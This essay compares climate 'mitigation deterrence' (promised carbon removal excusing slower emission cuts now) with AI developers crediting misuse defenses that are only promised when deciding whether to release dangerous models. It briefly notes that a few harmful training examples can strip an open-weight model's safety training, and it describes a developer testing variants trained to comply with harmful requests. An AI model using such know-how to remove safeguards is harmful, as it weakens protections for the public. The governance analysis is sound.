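# Mitigation deterrence in climate policy and the credit given to promised AI misuse defenses

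## Mitigation deterrence and the AI release decision it is compared with

In climate policy, mitigation deterrence occurs when introducing, or merely considering, another way of dealing with climate change reduces or delays cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. A leading example is carbon dioxide removal, which takes carbon dioxide back out of the air. A government that expects to remove a great deal of carbon dioxide in 2060 may feel less need to cut emissions now. If the removal then falls short, the world ends up warmer than if nobody had counted on it.

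A similar argument can arise in decisions about artificial intelligence. Suppose a developer has a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a pathogen, and defenses against such misuse are in development but do not yet work at the scale needed. May the developer count those defenses when deciding whether to release the model today? Nobody appears to have applied the term mitigation deterrence to this question, so the comparison is an analogy whose usefulness has not yet been shown.

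### Emission cuts, removal and the carbon budget

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so warming depends roughly on the total that people have ever emitted. The world therefore has a carbon budget, which is the amount it can still emit for a given chance of staying under a temperature limit. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget for 1.5 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels at 150 billion tonnes. Emissions from fossil fuels and land-use change will total about 43.3 billion tonnes this year, a rate that would use up the budget in less than four years.

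Emission cuts, which climate policy calls mitigation, slow the release of carbon dioxide into the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide removal (CDR, also known as negative emissions) takes the gas out of the air and stores it durably. Methods include planting forests and filtering air with chemical sorbents. The most widely used method in climate models is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), in which plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow and an operator turns them into energy, then captures and stores the resulting gas. Forests already remove substantial amounts, but the newer methods remove very little. By the Global Carbon Project's figures, a year of removal by these newer methods offsets less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions.

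Even at that size, removal lets a climate plan include more emissions on paper. *Life in the hole*, by Markusson, McLaren and colleagues, describes two ways this happens. Removal can balance residual emissions, which are the hardest to eliminate, and it can make room for overshoot, a period above the temperature limit that planners mean to reverse later. In both cases, emissions minus removals must not exceed the budget. If the budget is 150 billion tonnes and a plan assumes 100 billion tonnes of future removal, the plan can include 250 billion tonnes of emissions and still balance. But much of the emitting comes before the removal, and if the removal never happens, the plan was 100 billion tonnes over budget from the start.

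The UN Environment Programme's October assessment calls a breach of 1.5 °C "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). On the lowest path that UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8 °C around the middle of the century, then declines through a combination of steep emission cuts and growing removal. The scenarios that return to 1.5 °C by 2100 all need substantial CDR, according to JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026). IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* estimates that reversing each 0.1 °C means permanently removing about five years' worth of current global emissions. Returning from 1.7 °C to 1.5 °C would therefore mean removing about ten years' worth. UNEP thinks even optimistic growth in CDR is unlikely to lower temperatures by more than a few tenths of a degree this century, as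 Argus Media reported.

The world now needs both emissions cuts and carbon removal, and hardly anyone in this debate thinks that developing removal is a mistake. The dispute is over how far the expectation of future removal can justify slower emissions cuts now.

### What the term covers, and why its authors avoided "moral hazard"

*Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies* (Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield, 2018) defines mitigation deterrence as "the prospect of reduced or delayed mitigation" that results from introducing or considering another climate intervention. The word "prospect" leaves open that people could see the effect coming and prevent it. Because the definition includes "considering", the effect can occur even if nobody builds anything; discussing removal or including it in a model can be enough. The other intervention can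 be almost anything. The paper mentions solar geoengineering, adaptation to climate change, which people worried in the 1990s would weaken efforts to limit it, and new clean-energy technology, when hopes for it delay the use of existing technology.

Mitigation deterrence, defined this way, is not bad in itself. If removal did everything that an emission cut does, and arrived on time, swapping one for the other might do no harm. The harm comes when the alternative is late or fails, when it lacks the side benefits of cutting emissions (such as cleaner air), or when it shifts burdens onto people who did less to cause the problem. Markusson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by McLaren, argue that the more decision-makers overrate removal as a substitute for emission cuts, the more likely they are to hold back on cuts and the more damage they do by holding back. A promise can also lead to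 harm in other ways, some of which can occur even if the promise is kept.

Earlier writers mostly called this problem moral hazard, a term from insurance. People with flood insurance may build more houses on flood plains because someone else will bear part of the loss. Markusson and colleagues think the term is misleading because it implies an autonomous actor who weighs a knowable, manageable risk and rationally takes more of it. In climate policy, there may be no such actor. Each step in a sequence like this can be reasonable by itself: a modeller includes BECCS because it is plausible and cheap on paper, the caveats are left out of the summary for policymakers, a minister cites the summary, and an oil company cites the minister.

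The choice of term affects the remedy. If the problem is one misinformed decision-maker, scientists should be able to fix it by repeating that removal must supplement emission cuts and never replace them. The paper argues that such reminders are unlikely to be enough, because interests and institutions shape which promises people find credible. It offers an openly Marxian explanation of how promised technologies protect existing investments. A reader can reject this explanation and still accept the definition, which is all the comparison with AI requires.

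### How a developer decides on a release

A capability release makes a model's abilities available to outsiders. When those abilities are dangerous, the decision to release them depends on the estimated risk of misuse, the safeguards the developer builds in, the defenses that exist in the wider world, and how much risk is acceptable.

The estimate concerns how much harm outsiders would do with the model beyond what they could do already. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes how the company applied this reasoning to its Inkling models. It trained variants of them to comply with harmful requests, found that they remained comparable to models anyone could already download, and concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. Such an argument does not depend on future defenses, which become tempting to invoke when the extra risk is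 real.

Safeguards act on the model or on access to it. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, keep hazardous material out of its training data, or filter and monitor what users do. Misuse defenses act outside the model and make an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful if it does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts these defenses by where they interrupt the chain of events. Its example is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails to trick a company's staff. The company can make its staff harder to identify (avoidance). It can train them to spot such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files (defense). It can plant false documents on its servers so that a successful thief gets less useful information (remedy).

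The last consideration is risk tolerance, the level of expected harm above which a release is unacceptable. Developers have no shared figure for it, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of practice across developers and jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese organizations Concordia AI and Z.AI, is one of the more explicit proposals. It compares the harm that society can absorb with what a model can do, who could get hold of it and where they would use it. The same model can therefore be acceptable or unacceptable to release, depending on how resilient the receiving society is "at the time of release". On a plain reading, a defense due next year does not count toward a release this year.

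Two more terms make that point easier to handle. A promised defense is a misuse defense that somebody has planned, funded or announced, or that people simply expect, but which does not yet work at the needed scale. Credit is the amount by which a decision-maker lets a defense lower the estimated risk. The test for release is then:

estimated risk − credit for defenses ≤ risk tolerance

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer estimates the expected harm from releasing a model at 10 units after allowing for safeguards, and will tolerate 5. A credit of 3 for defenses already in operation lowers the estimate to 7, so the developer withholds the model. If someone then credits a screening system due in two years with another 3, the estimate falls to 4 and the developer releases the model, only because of a system that does not yet protect anyone.

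The wait can be long. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that capable models might let people weaponize a pandemic-level virus quickly, while defending against one takes several years in the best case. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the timing formally. One policy in this economic model gives selected defenders the AI early and the public gets it later. Protection "only exists once they finish deploying it", so the early window gives them a real head start only if

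T_P < min(T_S, τ)

where T_P is the time at which the defenders have their protection running, T_S the time at which capable attackers obtain an equivalent model by some other route, and τ the date of public release. Access for defenders at time zero does not satisfy the condition, and neither does a budget or a signed contract.

According to the same paper, delaying release also has a downside. Well-funded attackers can steal a model, copy its behavior from a hosted version or use a foreign rival's model, and ordinary defenders often cannot. The paper's baseline assumes that capable attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after about 1.43. Nobody has measured these figures, but if the real ones are similar, withholding a model delays defenders longer than attackers. A fair estimate of the risk of release has to account for this.

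### Hosted releases and open weights

A promised defense matters more when the developer can't change course if it fails to appear. With a hosted release, the model stays on the provider's computers and people use it over the internet. The provider can watch for abuse, close accounts and, if necessary, switch the model off. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an order barring foreign nationals from two of its models arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon on 12 June 2026, and the company decided it could comply only by disabling both for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that it had done so by the next day. Anthropic objected strongly to the order but had no difficulty carrying it out.

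An open-weight release puts the model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, online for anyone to download, and no one can recall the copies afterward. Many safeguards are lost too. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that the provider's monitoring and filtering no longer apply once people run the model themselves. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data lasts better, although a user can still give the model the missing information.

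The contrast is slightly less sharp than this suggests. Switching off a hosted model does not undo what users have already done with it, and restricted weights can leak. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Developers can also release a model in stages. The developer of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 first gave access to vetted security partners, then offered wider access over the internet, and released the weights last. Each stage before the last gives the developer a chance to check whether the expected defenses are in place.

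### The comparison

| Climate policy | AI release | Part it plays in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions now | Withholding a capability, or releasing it with safeguards that hold | The present action, which is available today and has a cost |
| Future carbon removal | A promised defense | The later measure that people expect to make up for doing less now |
| Carbon budget | Risk tolerance | The limit that the sum has to respect |

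The last row is the loosest, since scientists can express a carbon budget in tonnes and nobody has an agreed unit for tolerable misuse.

The middle row needs defending because researchers in AI governance have already drawn a different climate parallel, which does not involve carbon removal. In a footnote, Bernardi and colleagues compare measures that change or restrict an AI capability to climate mitigation, and society's defenses to climate adaptation. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to their paper, gives flood defenses and changing crops as examples of adaptation.

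Their comparison with adaptation describes misuse defenses better than a comparison with carbon removal does. Removal is meant to undo the cause of warming, since a tonne of carbon dioxide taken out of the air and kept out no longer warms the planet. Adaptation, such as building a sea wall, leaves the gas in the air and limits the harm. Misuse defenses also limit harm without removing its source. When a hospital patches its software, the model that could have found the flaw is still in circulation, and other hospitals are no safer.

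Removal is still the closer match for how a promised defense is used in an argument. A climate plan counts future removal now and allows more emissions because of it, and a developer does the same by crediting a defense that does not yet work. The idea of deterrence does not depend on this choice, because the definition in Markusson and colleagues also covers adaptation. If anything, the mismatch should make a developer more careful. Removal that arrived late but in full could still bring the concentration of carbon dioxide back down, though it would not undo every effect of the warmer years. A defense that arrives late does nothing about earlier attacks, and it must then keep working for as long as the model is in circulation.

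Anyone judging a release therefore has to decide when a defense that does not yet work can justify a lower risk estimate for a release made now.

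## What was promised of carbon removal and what was delivered

For more than thirty years, climate policy has given credit to technologies before they worked, so many of the promises can now be compared with the results. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) traces this history through five ways of stating the world's climate goal, each accompanied by technologies that were expected to help meet it. Carbon removal appears throughout, first as forests and later as machines.

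### Five targets and the technologies that went with them

| Climate goal | Promised technology | What had come of it by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable greenhouse gas concentrations (Rio, 1992) | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, larger forest sinks | Nuclear power barely grew for decades; land use still released more carbon than it absorbed |
| Percentage cuts in emissions (Kyoto, 1997) | Efficiency, switching to cleaner fuels, carbon capture on fossil power plants | Efficiency and fuel switching arrived in part; carbon capture got little further than research facilities |
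| A limit in parts per million (Copenhagen, 2009) | Carbon capture on fossil plants, with BECCS emerging | Negligible deployment |
| A cumulative carbon budget (Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012) | Negative emissions, mainly BECCS | Negligible, with much of the captured gas going to extract more oil |
| A temperature limit (Paris, 2015) | BECCS, direct air capture and other removal, partly to reverse overshoot | Unproven at scale |

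This history draws its examples mainly from Britain. In the first phase, the British government placed a "non-fossil-fuel obligation" on electricity companies to support nuclear power and renewables. High costs and public concern stalled the nuclear revival, and the industry completed only one more plant. Efficiency and fuel switching did better, but economic growth offset much of the gain from efficiency. Worldwide, cleaner fuels mostly added to existing capacity instead of replacing it.

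Carbon capture and storage (CCS) may have done more harm than the other promised technologies, because people built power plants expecting it to be added later. CCS catches carbon dioxide at a power plant and stores it underground, and its backers promised that it would cut a fossil plant's emissions by up to 90%. Developers could therefore present a new coal plant as "capture-ready", meaning that the equipment could be fitted later. McLaren and Markusson say this promise of "CCS-readiness" helped the construction of new fossil plants to continue. They don't estimate how many of those plants would not have been built without it, so the size of the effect is unknown. This is the case in their history most like an open-weight release, because a coal plant can run for decades whether or not the capture equipment ever arrives.

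The history is limited as evidence about promises in general because nearly every technology it follows disappointed. It hardly covers solar power, which became cheap much faster than most forecasters expected, and including solar would improve the success rate. McLaren and Markusson also accept that people may have made the promises in good faith. Whether the promises slowed emission cuts is a separate question, and it is harder to answer than whether the technologies were delivered.

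### How BECCS entered the models

Kenneth Möllersten and Michael Obersteiner proposed the idea behind BECCS in 2001. Oil and gas companies were already experimenting with capturing carbon from fossil fuels, which could at best bring a power station's emissions close to zero. Möllersten and Obersteiner realized that if the station burned wood or crops instead, its net emissions could fall below zero. According to Bloomberg's *The scientists who popularized carbon capture have a warning about it* (2025), they belonged to a group of scientists looking for a backup in case renewable energy and other measures failed to grow in time.

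Bioenergy with CCS was easy to add to the integrated assessment models that climate planners use, which represent the economy, the energy system and the climate together and usually search for the cheapest path to a chosen target. As McLaren (2020) points out in *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*, these models already contained both technologies, so modellers only had to combine them.

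Adding CCS on fossil plants to the models had already slowed the near-term emission cuts in the cheapest path. In the simulations, it cost less to keep expanding coal and gas power and fit the capture equipment later than to phase those fuels out. BECCS allowed even slower cuts, since in theory it could remove carbon dioxide that had already been emitted. Scientists working with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, took up BECCS at a meeting in 2007 and included it in their scenarios.

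At that stage BECCS was optional. Earlier modelling had suggested that it was largely unnecessary, or too expensive at scale, for holding carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million, the goal that many governments came to favor. It appealed because it made a much stricter goal of 350 parts per million look affordable. But as emissions kept rising, BECCS became harder to treat as optional.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has a remaining budget of 500 billion. If emissions start falling now in a straight line, they can take 25 years to reach zero, since half of 40 × 25 is 500. If they stay at 40 billion for another ten years, they use up 400 billion tonnes, and the remaining 100 billion allow a decline of only five years. A modeller who assumes that the energy system needs at least 20 years to change will then find no solution,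 because a 20-year decline emits another 400 billion tonnes and exceeds the budget by 300 billion. The model has a solution again if the modeller adds 300 billion tonnes of carbon removal later in the century.

McLaren and Markusson write that, with emissions still rising, removing carbon later was almost the only way for climate models to reach the desired concentrations or budgets. By 2014 the IPCC's fifth assessment drew on many modelling exercises that included BECCS, although CCS, on which BECCS depends, had barely materialized. Modellers had originally included BECCS because it lowered the cost of meeting the target, but by then most of them could not meet the target without it.

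Some modellers instead assumed that people would use much less energy. *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) notes that emissions have since risen past the paths in those scenarios. Critics of BECCS warned that growing so much fuel would compete with food production and wildlife for land, but other modellers found such doubts hard to act on, because a model without BECCS might produce no plan at all. According to McLaren, very few modellers moved away from negative emissions in response to the criticism. Some added other removal methods to make up for limits on BECCS.

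Möllersten and Obersteiner are unhappy with how their idea has been used. Shortly before the UN climate summit of November 2025, they told Bloomberg that they had meant carbon removal to add to emission cuts, and that countries were treating it as a substitute for the cuts they found hard. Obersteiner recalled stressing that it "should never be used as an excuse to delay emission reductions", and also said that "we should go to hell, because we created overshoot." Laurie Laybourn, who directs a think tank on climate risk, blamed the spread of the model results to people who used them "without knowing the assumptions and caveats". These are recollections, and they don't show how much the idea displaced emission cuts. But if Möllersten and Obersteiner remember correctly, their clear warning did not prevent the use they had warned against.

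### What removal delivers now

*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026), an international assessment now in its third edition, gives the fullest count of current removal. In its chapter *Current levels of CDR*, Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026) estimate that new and regrowing forests take up about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Novel methods, which include BECCS and direct air capture, removed 2.04 million tonnes in 2025, up from 1.4 million in 2023. The 2025 total is roughly a thousandth of what forests removed.

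BECCS contributed 0.51 million tonnes, all from three American ethanol plants that capture the carbon dioxide they give off while making fuel. None of them uses wood or is the kind of power station that Möllersten and Obersteiner had in mind. The total was lower than in 2023 because the largest of the three, in Illinois, stopped injecting carbon dioxide in October 2024 after fluid migrated in its storage reservoir. It did not resume until September 2025.

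Even the half-million tonnes is a gross figure that leaves out the emissions from growing the crops, clearing land for them and making the ethanol. Smith and colleagues cite one estimate that a plant of this type can emit 1.68 tonnes for every tonne it captures when the whole system is counted. Another analyst might reasonably object that the ethanol would have been made anyway, and so credit the capture equipment with nearly everything it catches. Whether the equipment counts as a success therefore depends on what would have happened without it.

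Direct air capture removed about 1,500 tonnes in 2025. An earlier edition of the assessment put the 2023 total at 4,000 tonnes, on the assumption that Orca, the only plant then operating, ran at full capacity. Registry data later showed that Orca had captured far less. Smith and colleagues now say that output grew 18-fold between 2023 and 2025, which implies under 100 tonnes for 2023. The earlier estimate was therefore more than 40 times too high, even though it was for a plant already in operation.

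Forecasts were also too high. The first edition used company announcements to project that novel removal could grow from 1 million tonnes in 2022 to more than 11 million in 2025, but it only doubled. A major reason was the delay of a single project, Summit Carbon Solutions' plan to collect carbon dioxide from 30 ethanol plants in the American Midwest and pipe it to North Dakota for burial. Local opposition held up the pipeline, and construction is now on hold until 2028. Carbon capture already works at three ethanol plants, so it was not the obstacle.

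Companies say they hope to remove about 42 million tonnes a year by 2030. Smith and colleagues counted only plants that are operating or under construction and estimated 8.4 million tonnes, assuming all of them open and run as planned. In recent years, actual increases have reached only 20% of projected capacity.

### What governments are counting on

Lamb and colleagues compare governments' carbon removal pledges with scenarios in which countries immediately begin steep emissions cuts and warming returns to below 1.5 °C by the end of the century. For 2030 the two are fairly close, at 2.5 billion tonnes a year in the pledges and 2.9 billion in the median scenario. By 2050 the pledges reach 3.6 billion, most of it from forests and other land, while the median scenario has 8.8 billion. No government has pledged the remaining 5.2 billion tonnes a year, well over half of the median scenario's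 total.

Governments can also abandon their pledges. The United States formally left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and Lamb and colleagues stopped counting its net-zero target, which raised their estimate of the 2050 gap by about 0.7 billion tonnes a year.

All these figures depend on the emission cuts happening. In the scenarios, gross emissions fall by 38% between 2025 and 2035, and nothing in current trends or pledges comes close to that. If ambitious cuts start ten years later, the removal needed between 2023 and 2100 rises from 841 to 1,005 billion tonnes, and the world spends 68 years above 1.5 °C instead of 55. There isn't enough land for forests to supply the extra removal, so all of it would have to come from the novel methods, which have delivered least so far. The amount needed from them rises from 380 to 577 billion tonnes.

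Countries' plans are often vague about how much carbon removal they will rely on. Stuart-Smith, White and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of states' dependence on carbon dioxide removal*, reviewed the climate strategies of 71 states, mostly as they stood in May 2024. Sixteen states indicated that they would rely on BECCS, and nine of those said how much removal they expected from it. Twelve indicated that they would rely on direct air capture, and five of those gave a quantity. Among the states with net-zero targets, 31% did not estimate their remaining emissions at net zero, so an outsider cannot work out how much removal they need.

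Where governments do give numbers, they project far more removal than is achieved today. Britain projects that BECCS will remove 52 to 58 million tonnes a year in 2050, more than a hundred times what BECCS removed worldwide in 2025, and expects to import about half of the biomass. Switzerland projects 4.9 million tonnes a year from direct air capture, over 3,000 times what the technology removed worldwide in 2025. Forest projections can fail too. Finland cut its forecast for the amount its land would absorb in 2035 from 22.7 million tonnes to 2.8 million, partly because of new ways of measuring emissions from drained peatland.

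Sometimes a plan's reliance on carbon removal is hard to find. Australia's long-term strategy refers to 215 million tonnes of emissions at net zero "before offsets". Stuart-Smith and colleagues traced that figure to a separate modelling document, which Australia had not submitted to the UN, and found that the figure already took 38 million tonnes of BECCS removal into account. The strategy describes BECCS as something Australia could take up if the technology emerged faster than expected, so someone who read only the strategy would think the plan worked without it.

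Many governments acknowledge the risk. The American strategy, for example, noted that neither BECCS nor direct air capture had a "large-scale proof of concept". Yet many countries that express such doubts still rely heavily on these methods. In the terms of the release test, they mention the uncertainty but still give the methods full credit.

Stuart-Smith and colleagues tested the effect of a shortfall in carbon removal on 97 IPCC pathways that limit warming to 1.5 °C in 2100 with little or no overshoot. They deleted a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the removal from each and calculated the warming from the carbon dioxide left in the air. With full delivery, every pathway got back below 1.5 °C this century, but at each level of shortfall at least one did not. A shortfall of three-quarters is less extreme than it may sound, because removal at least quadruples by 2060 in about half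 of the pathways, and about three-quarters of it would be missing if it failed to grow.

### Who is paying in 2026

Carbon removal also depends on continued funding. Unlike electricity from a solar panel, carbon dioxide taken out of the air has few natural customers, and so far a handful of companies and governments have provided most of the money for novel removal methods.

The US Congress set aside $3.5 billion for direct air capture hubs in 2021. The Department of Energy had awarded $1.2 billion of it to 21 projects by early 2025, but it cancelled ten of them that October, according to Lebling, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Policymaking and governance*. By April 2026 the department had restored initial funding for the two largest, in Texas and Louisiana. The president's budget request would have nearly eliminated support for carbon removal, but Congress kept funding for 2026 almost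 unchanged. It is unclear whether agencies will spend the money as directed.

While the US carbon removal market retreats, other governments are increasing their support (Schumer, *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up*, 2026). Germany put €111 million for removal in its 2026 budget, and Britain intends to admit novel removal to its emissions trading scheme in 2029. On 2 December the European Commission announced signed and planned purchases worth over €120 million from 13 projects (*Commission mobilises first coalition of corporate buyers to invest over €120 million*, 2026).

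Private buyers are a bigger source of demand, and one of them dominates. *Voluntary demand for CDR* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies signed contracts for 30.2 million tonnes of novel removal in 2025, while suppliers received verified credits for only 1.25 million. For BECCS the figures were 20.8 million and 0.36 million. Most of these contracts are for removal in later years, so the gap is not a failure rate. But counting tonnes sold gives a far more encouraging picture than counting tonnes removed.

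Microsoft accounted for 82% of the novel tonnes contracted in 2024 and 2025. This year it told some suppliers that it was pausing further purchases and said that what it had already bought might be enough for its climate target, according to *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (Taiwan's Central News Agency, 2026). *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante* (Loupia, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by August Microsoft's purchases were down 80% on the same period a year earlier. In June, however, Frontier, a group of corporate buyers, committed another $915 million, with contracts that can run until 2040.

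The market may survive Microsoft's pause better than Microsoft's share of the contracts suggests. Rink (2026), in *Durable CDR Market Update*, calculates that purchases by everyone other than Microsoft and Frontier grew by an average of 151% a year between 2021 and 2025. These smaller buyers account for only 17% of the tonnes contracted but 90% of the tonnes delivered.

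## Whether the promise of removal caused the delay

Carbon removal has grown much more slowly than companies and modellers projected, and emissions have stayed high. That does not show that the promise of removal kept them high. Fossil fuels might have been just as cheap, and their producers just as influential, if nobody had ever thought of BECCS. The effect of a promise is the difference between two amounts:

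deterrence = emissions with the promise − emissions without it

Nobody can observe emissions in a world without the promise, so a study that aims to measure deterrence needs a stand-in for that world.

The timing doesn't settle the question either. Bednar (2025), in *Beyond Emissions Trading to a Negative Carbon Economy*, points out that adding removal to climate models made more ambitious scenarios possible from one IPCC assessment to the next, even though global emissions kept growing. Perhaps the scenarios reassured governments, which then cut emissions less. But governments may have failed to cut for other reasons, leaving modellers to add removal to keep the targets within reach. The history of BECCS supports at least part of this second account, because rising emissions made BECCS so hard to leave out of the models. Both accounts could be true, with each delay creating a need for promises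 that make the next delay easier.

### Why models substitute removal for cuts

*Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?*, a 2023 review by Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, finds that researchers commonly recognize mitigation deterrence in modelled pathways but disagree about whether it happens in the real world.

The models replace some emission cuts with removal because they minimize cost. Adding removal as an option can't make the cheapest plan more expensive, since the plan could always leave it out. If removal costs less than the most expensive emission cuts in the plan, it replaces them. Edenhofer, Franks and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, describe this as added flexibility between sectors, between countries and over time, which lowers the total cost.

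Flexibility over time matters most for deterrence, because models usually give future costs less weight than present ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that avoiding one more tonne of emissions costs $200 this year and removing a tonne in 2060 will cost $300. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the $300 counts as about $57 today, so the cheapest plan is to emit the tonne now and remove it later. Waiting would look slightly cheaper even if removal cost $1,000 a tonne in 2060.

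Other ways of making a target easier to meet can have the same result. *Identifying demand-side measures that matter most for Europe's decarbonisation* (2025) models a carbon-neutral Europe in which people use less energy. When lower demand in one sector made neutrality easier to reach, the cheapest way to keep net emissions at zero involved burning more fossil fuel.

The modelling result is therefore solid, but it describes an imaginary planner who minimizes cost and always carries out the removal decades later. The result is evidence about real emissions only if it led governments or companies to cut emissions more slowly. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* that removal could prolong fossil fuel use under some policies but bring net zero sooner under policies that pair it with rapid emission cuts.

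### Case studies of governments and industries

Some researchers have looked closely at particular countries and industries to find out whether anything similar happens outside the models. A 2024 special issue of *Environmental Science & Policy* collects several of these studies. Markusson, Buck and colleagues say in its introduction, *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, that the earlier debate was mostly abstract and that few studies had examined how deterrence works in practice.

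One case concerns Danish plans for biochar, a charcoal made from plant matter that can store carbon in soil. Denmark expected biochar to supply 10% of its 2030 emissions goal. When Hougaard (2024) studied the plan in *Enacting biochar as a climate solution in Denmark*, nobody in the country was using biochar outside research experiments and test sites. Hougaard examined documents, observed meetings, visited sites and interviewed people to find out how it had gained such a large role. Scientists, officials, politicians and the media had each treated biochar as a workable solution, without anyone openly coordinating them, and together this let Denmark's livestock-heavy farming continue much as before.

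Hougaard concludes that this "possibly constitutes" mitigation deterrence, and the caution is justified. Without biochar, the government might have demanded larger cuts from farmers, in which case the promise delayed cuts. But it might also have set an easier goal and left farm emissions the same. Documents and interviews can show how officials justified the plan, but it is much harder to learn from them what officials would have done without biochar.

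Denmark had rejected storing carbon dioxide underground, but in 2020 it made carbon capture and storage a key part of its plan for 2030. Hougaard and Christiansen (2026), in *From rejection to reliance on carbon capture and storage in Denmark*, say that this "likely" amounts to deterrence. The reversal allows a comparison of policy before and after it, although other influences on Danish climate policy may have changed in the same years.

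Removal is linked more directly to emissions where the law lets one count against the other. The EU's Effort Sharing Regulation sets national limits on emissions from transport and several other sectors. In the special issue, Brad and Schneider find that governments can use carbon absorbed by forests and other land to offset some of those emissions. If the limit is binding, each tonne of credit allows another tonne of emissions, even if no one becomes complacent. Whether the rule raises emissions overall depends on what limit legislators would have agreed to without it.

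In another of the papers, Stanley finds that measuring forest carbon more accurately led to more offset credits, even though the forests absorbed no more carbon. Companies could then use the extra credits to justify emissions elsewhere.

The Swiss case is about what people expect of removal. Von Rothkirch and colleagues found that people involved in climate policy disagreed about which emissions were impossible to eliminate, and that policymakers said little about the disagreement. Emissions that are merely expensive or unpopular to cut can then be treated as unavoidable. Many of the people in the study knew about the risk of deterrence, but as Markusson and colleagues report, they tended to respond by saying "we need all the options" and did not discuss it much further.

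*Beyond 'doing both'*, an opinion article that builds on the Swiss study, objects to the common statement that the world needs both removal and emission cuts. It argues that the statement is empty unless the speaker says how large the cuts must be and how small a part removal can play. The request seems reasonable, but the article doesn't test whether more careful wording changes anyone's plans.

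Companies can use the promise of removal too. *Imagining circular carbon* (Palm, Tilsted and colleagues, 2024) examines a vision of the future in which the petrochemical industry uses carbon captured from the air, rather than oil, as a raw material for plastics. This would not necessarily count as removal, because burning the plastic puts the carbon back into the air. According to the introduction to the special issue, the vision relieves companies of the need to plan for using less oil.

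For *How are oil and gas firms integrating carbon dioxide removal into their climate strategies?*, Lamb, Low and colleagues read the annual and sustainability reports that 12 oil and gas companies, including Saudi Aramco, Petrobras and ExxonMobil, published in 2024. The 12 companies produced 27% of the world's oil and gas in 2022. All had net-zero targets but were vague about how they would expand removal. The researchers conclude that removal "may well serve" to help the industry hedge against climate policy and delay decarbonization.

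Deterrence is hard to test in oil companies because they already have strong financial reasons to keep producing. If a company would have drilled the same wells anyway, the promise of carbon removal gives it a better excuse without increasing emissions. The excuse matters if it persuades a government to regulate the company less or investors to keep funding it. Company reports alone can't show whether either happened.

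The special issue's papers are all about Europe, as its editors acknowledge, and the introduction reports no measurement of what emissions would have been without the promise of removal. Markusson and colleagues nonetheless write that promoting removal "systematically reduces the pressure on achieving emissions reduction, or introduces risks of this happening". Most of the cases they describe support only the claim about risk.

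### Experiments on the public

Experiments can supply the missing comparison by randomly assigning some people to read about removal and others to read something else, then comparing the groups' support for emission cuts. If the groups are large enough, any substantial difference in support probably comes from what they read.

Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, surveyed 984 American adults. They found that reading about removal in general, BECCS or direct air capture made climate change seem less threatening, which reduced support for policies to cut emissions. This indirect effect is weaker evidence than it may sound, because the researchers randomly assigned what people read but not how threatened they felt afterward. The link between feeling less threatened and supporting fewer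 policies is therefore a statistical association. The reading could also have increased support in some other way, for example by reminding people that climate change is serious.

In two later experiments, the same four researchers found much weaker effects, which were very small or absent depending on the design, according to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support* (2022). Hart, one of the researchers, said that people communicating with the public shouldn't be overly concerned about discussing removal.

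*Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2022) reports the largest test, a set of three experiments with about 340,000 Facebook users. Merk and Wagner showed the users advertisements for a large American environmental charity. Some advertisements discussed cutting emissions, while others discussed carbon removal or solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The researchers measured how many people "liked" the charity's page or signed up for its newsletter, and found little or no consistent evidence that discussing these technologies weakened or strengthened engagement.

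The overall result hides a fairly large difference in newsletter sign-ups:

| Advertisement | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Removal as a distraction from cutting emissions | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Removal as a way to avoid cutting emissions | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |

Mentioning removal reduced sign-ups by more than a third among liberals and by more than half among moderates. The difference among conservatives was not statistically significant.

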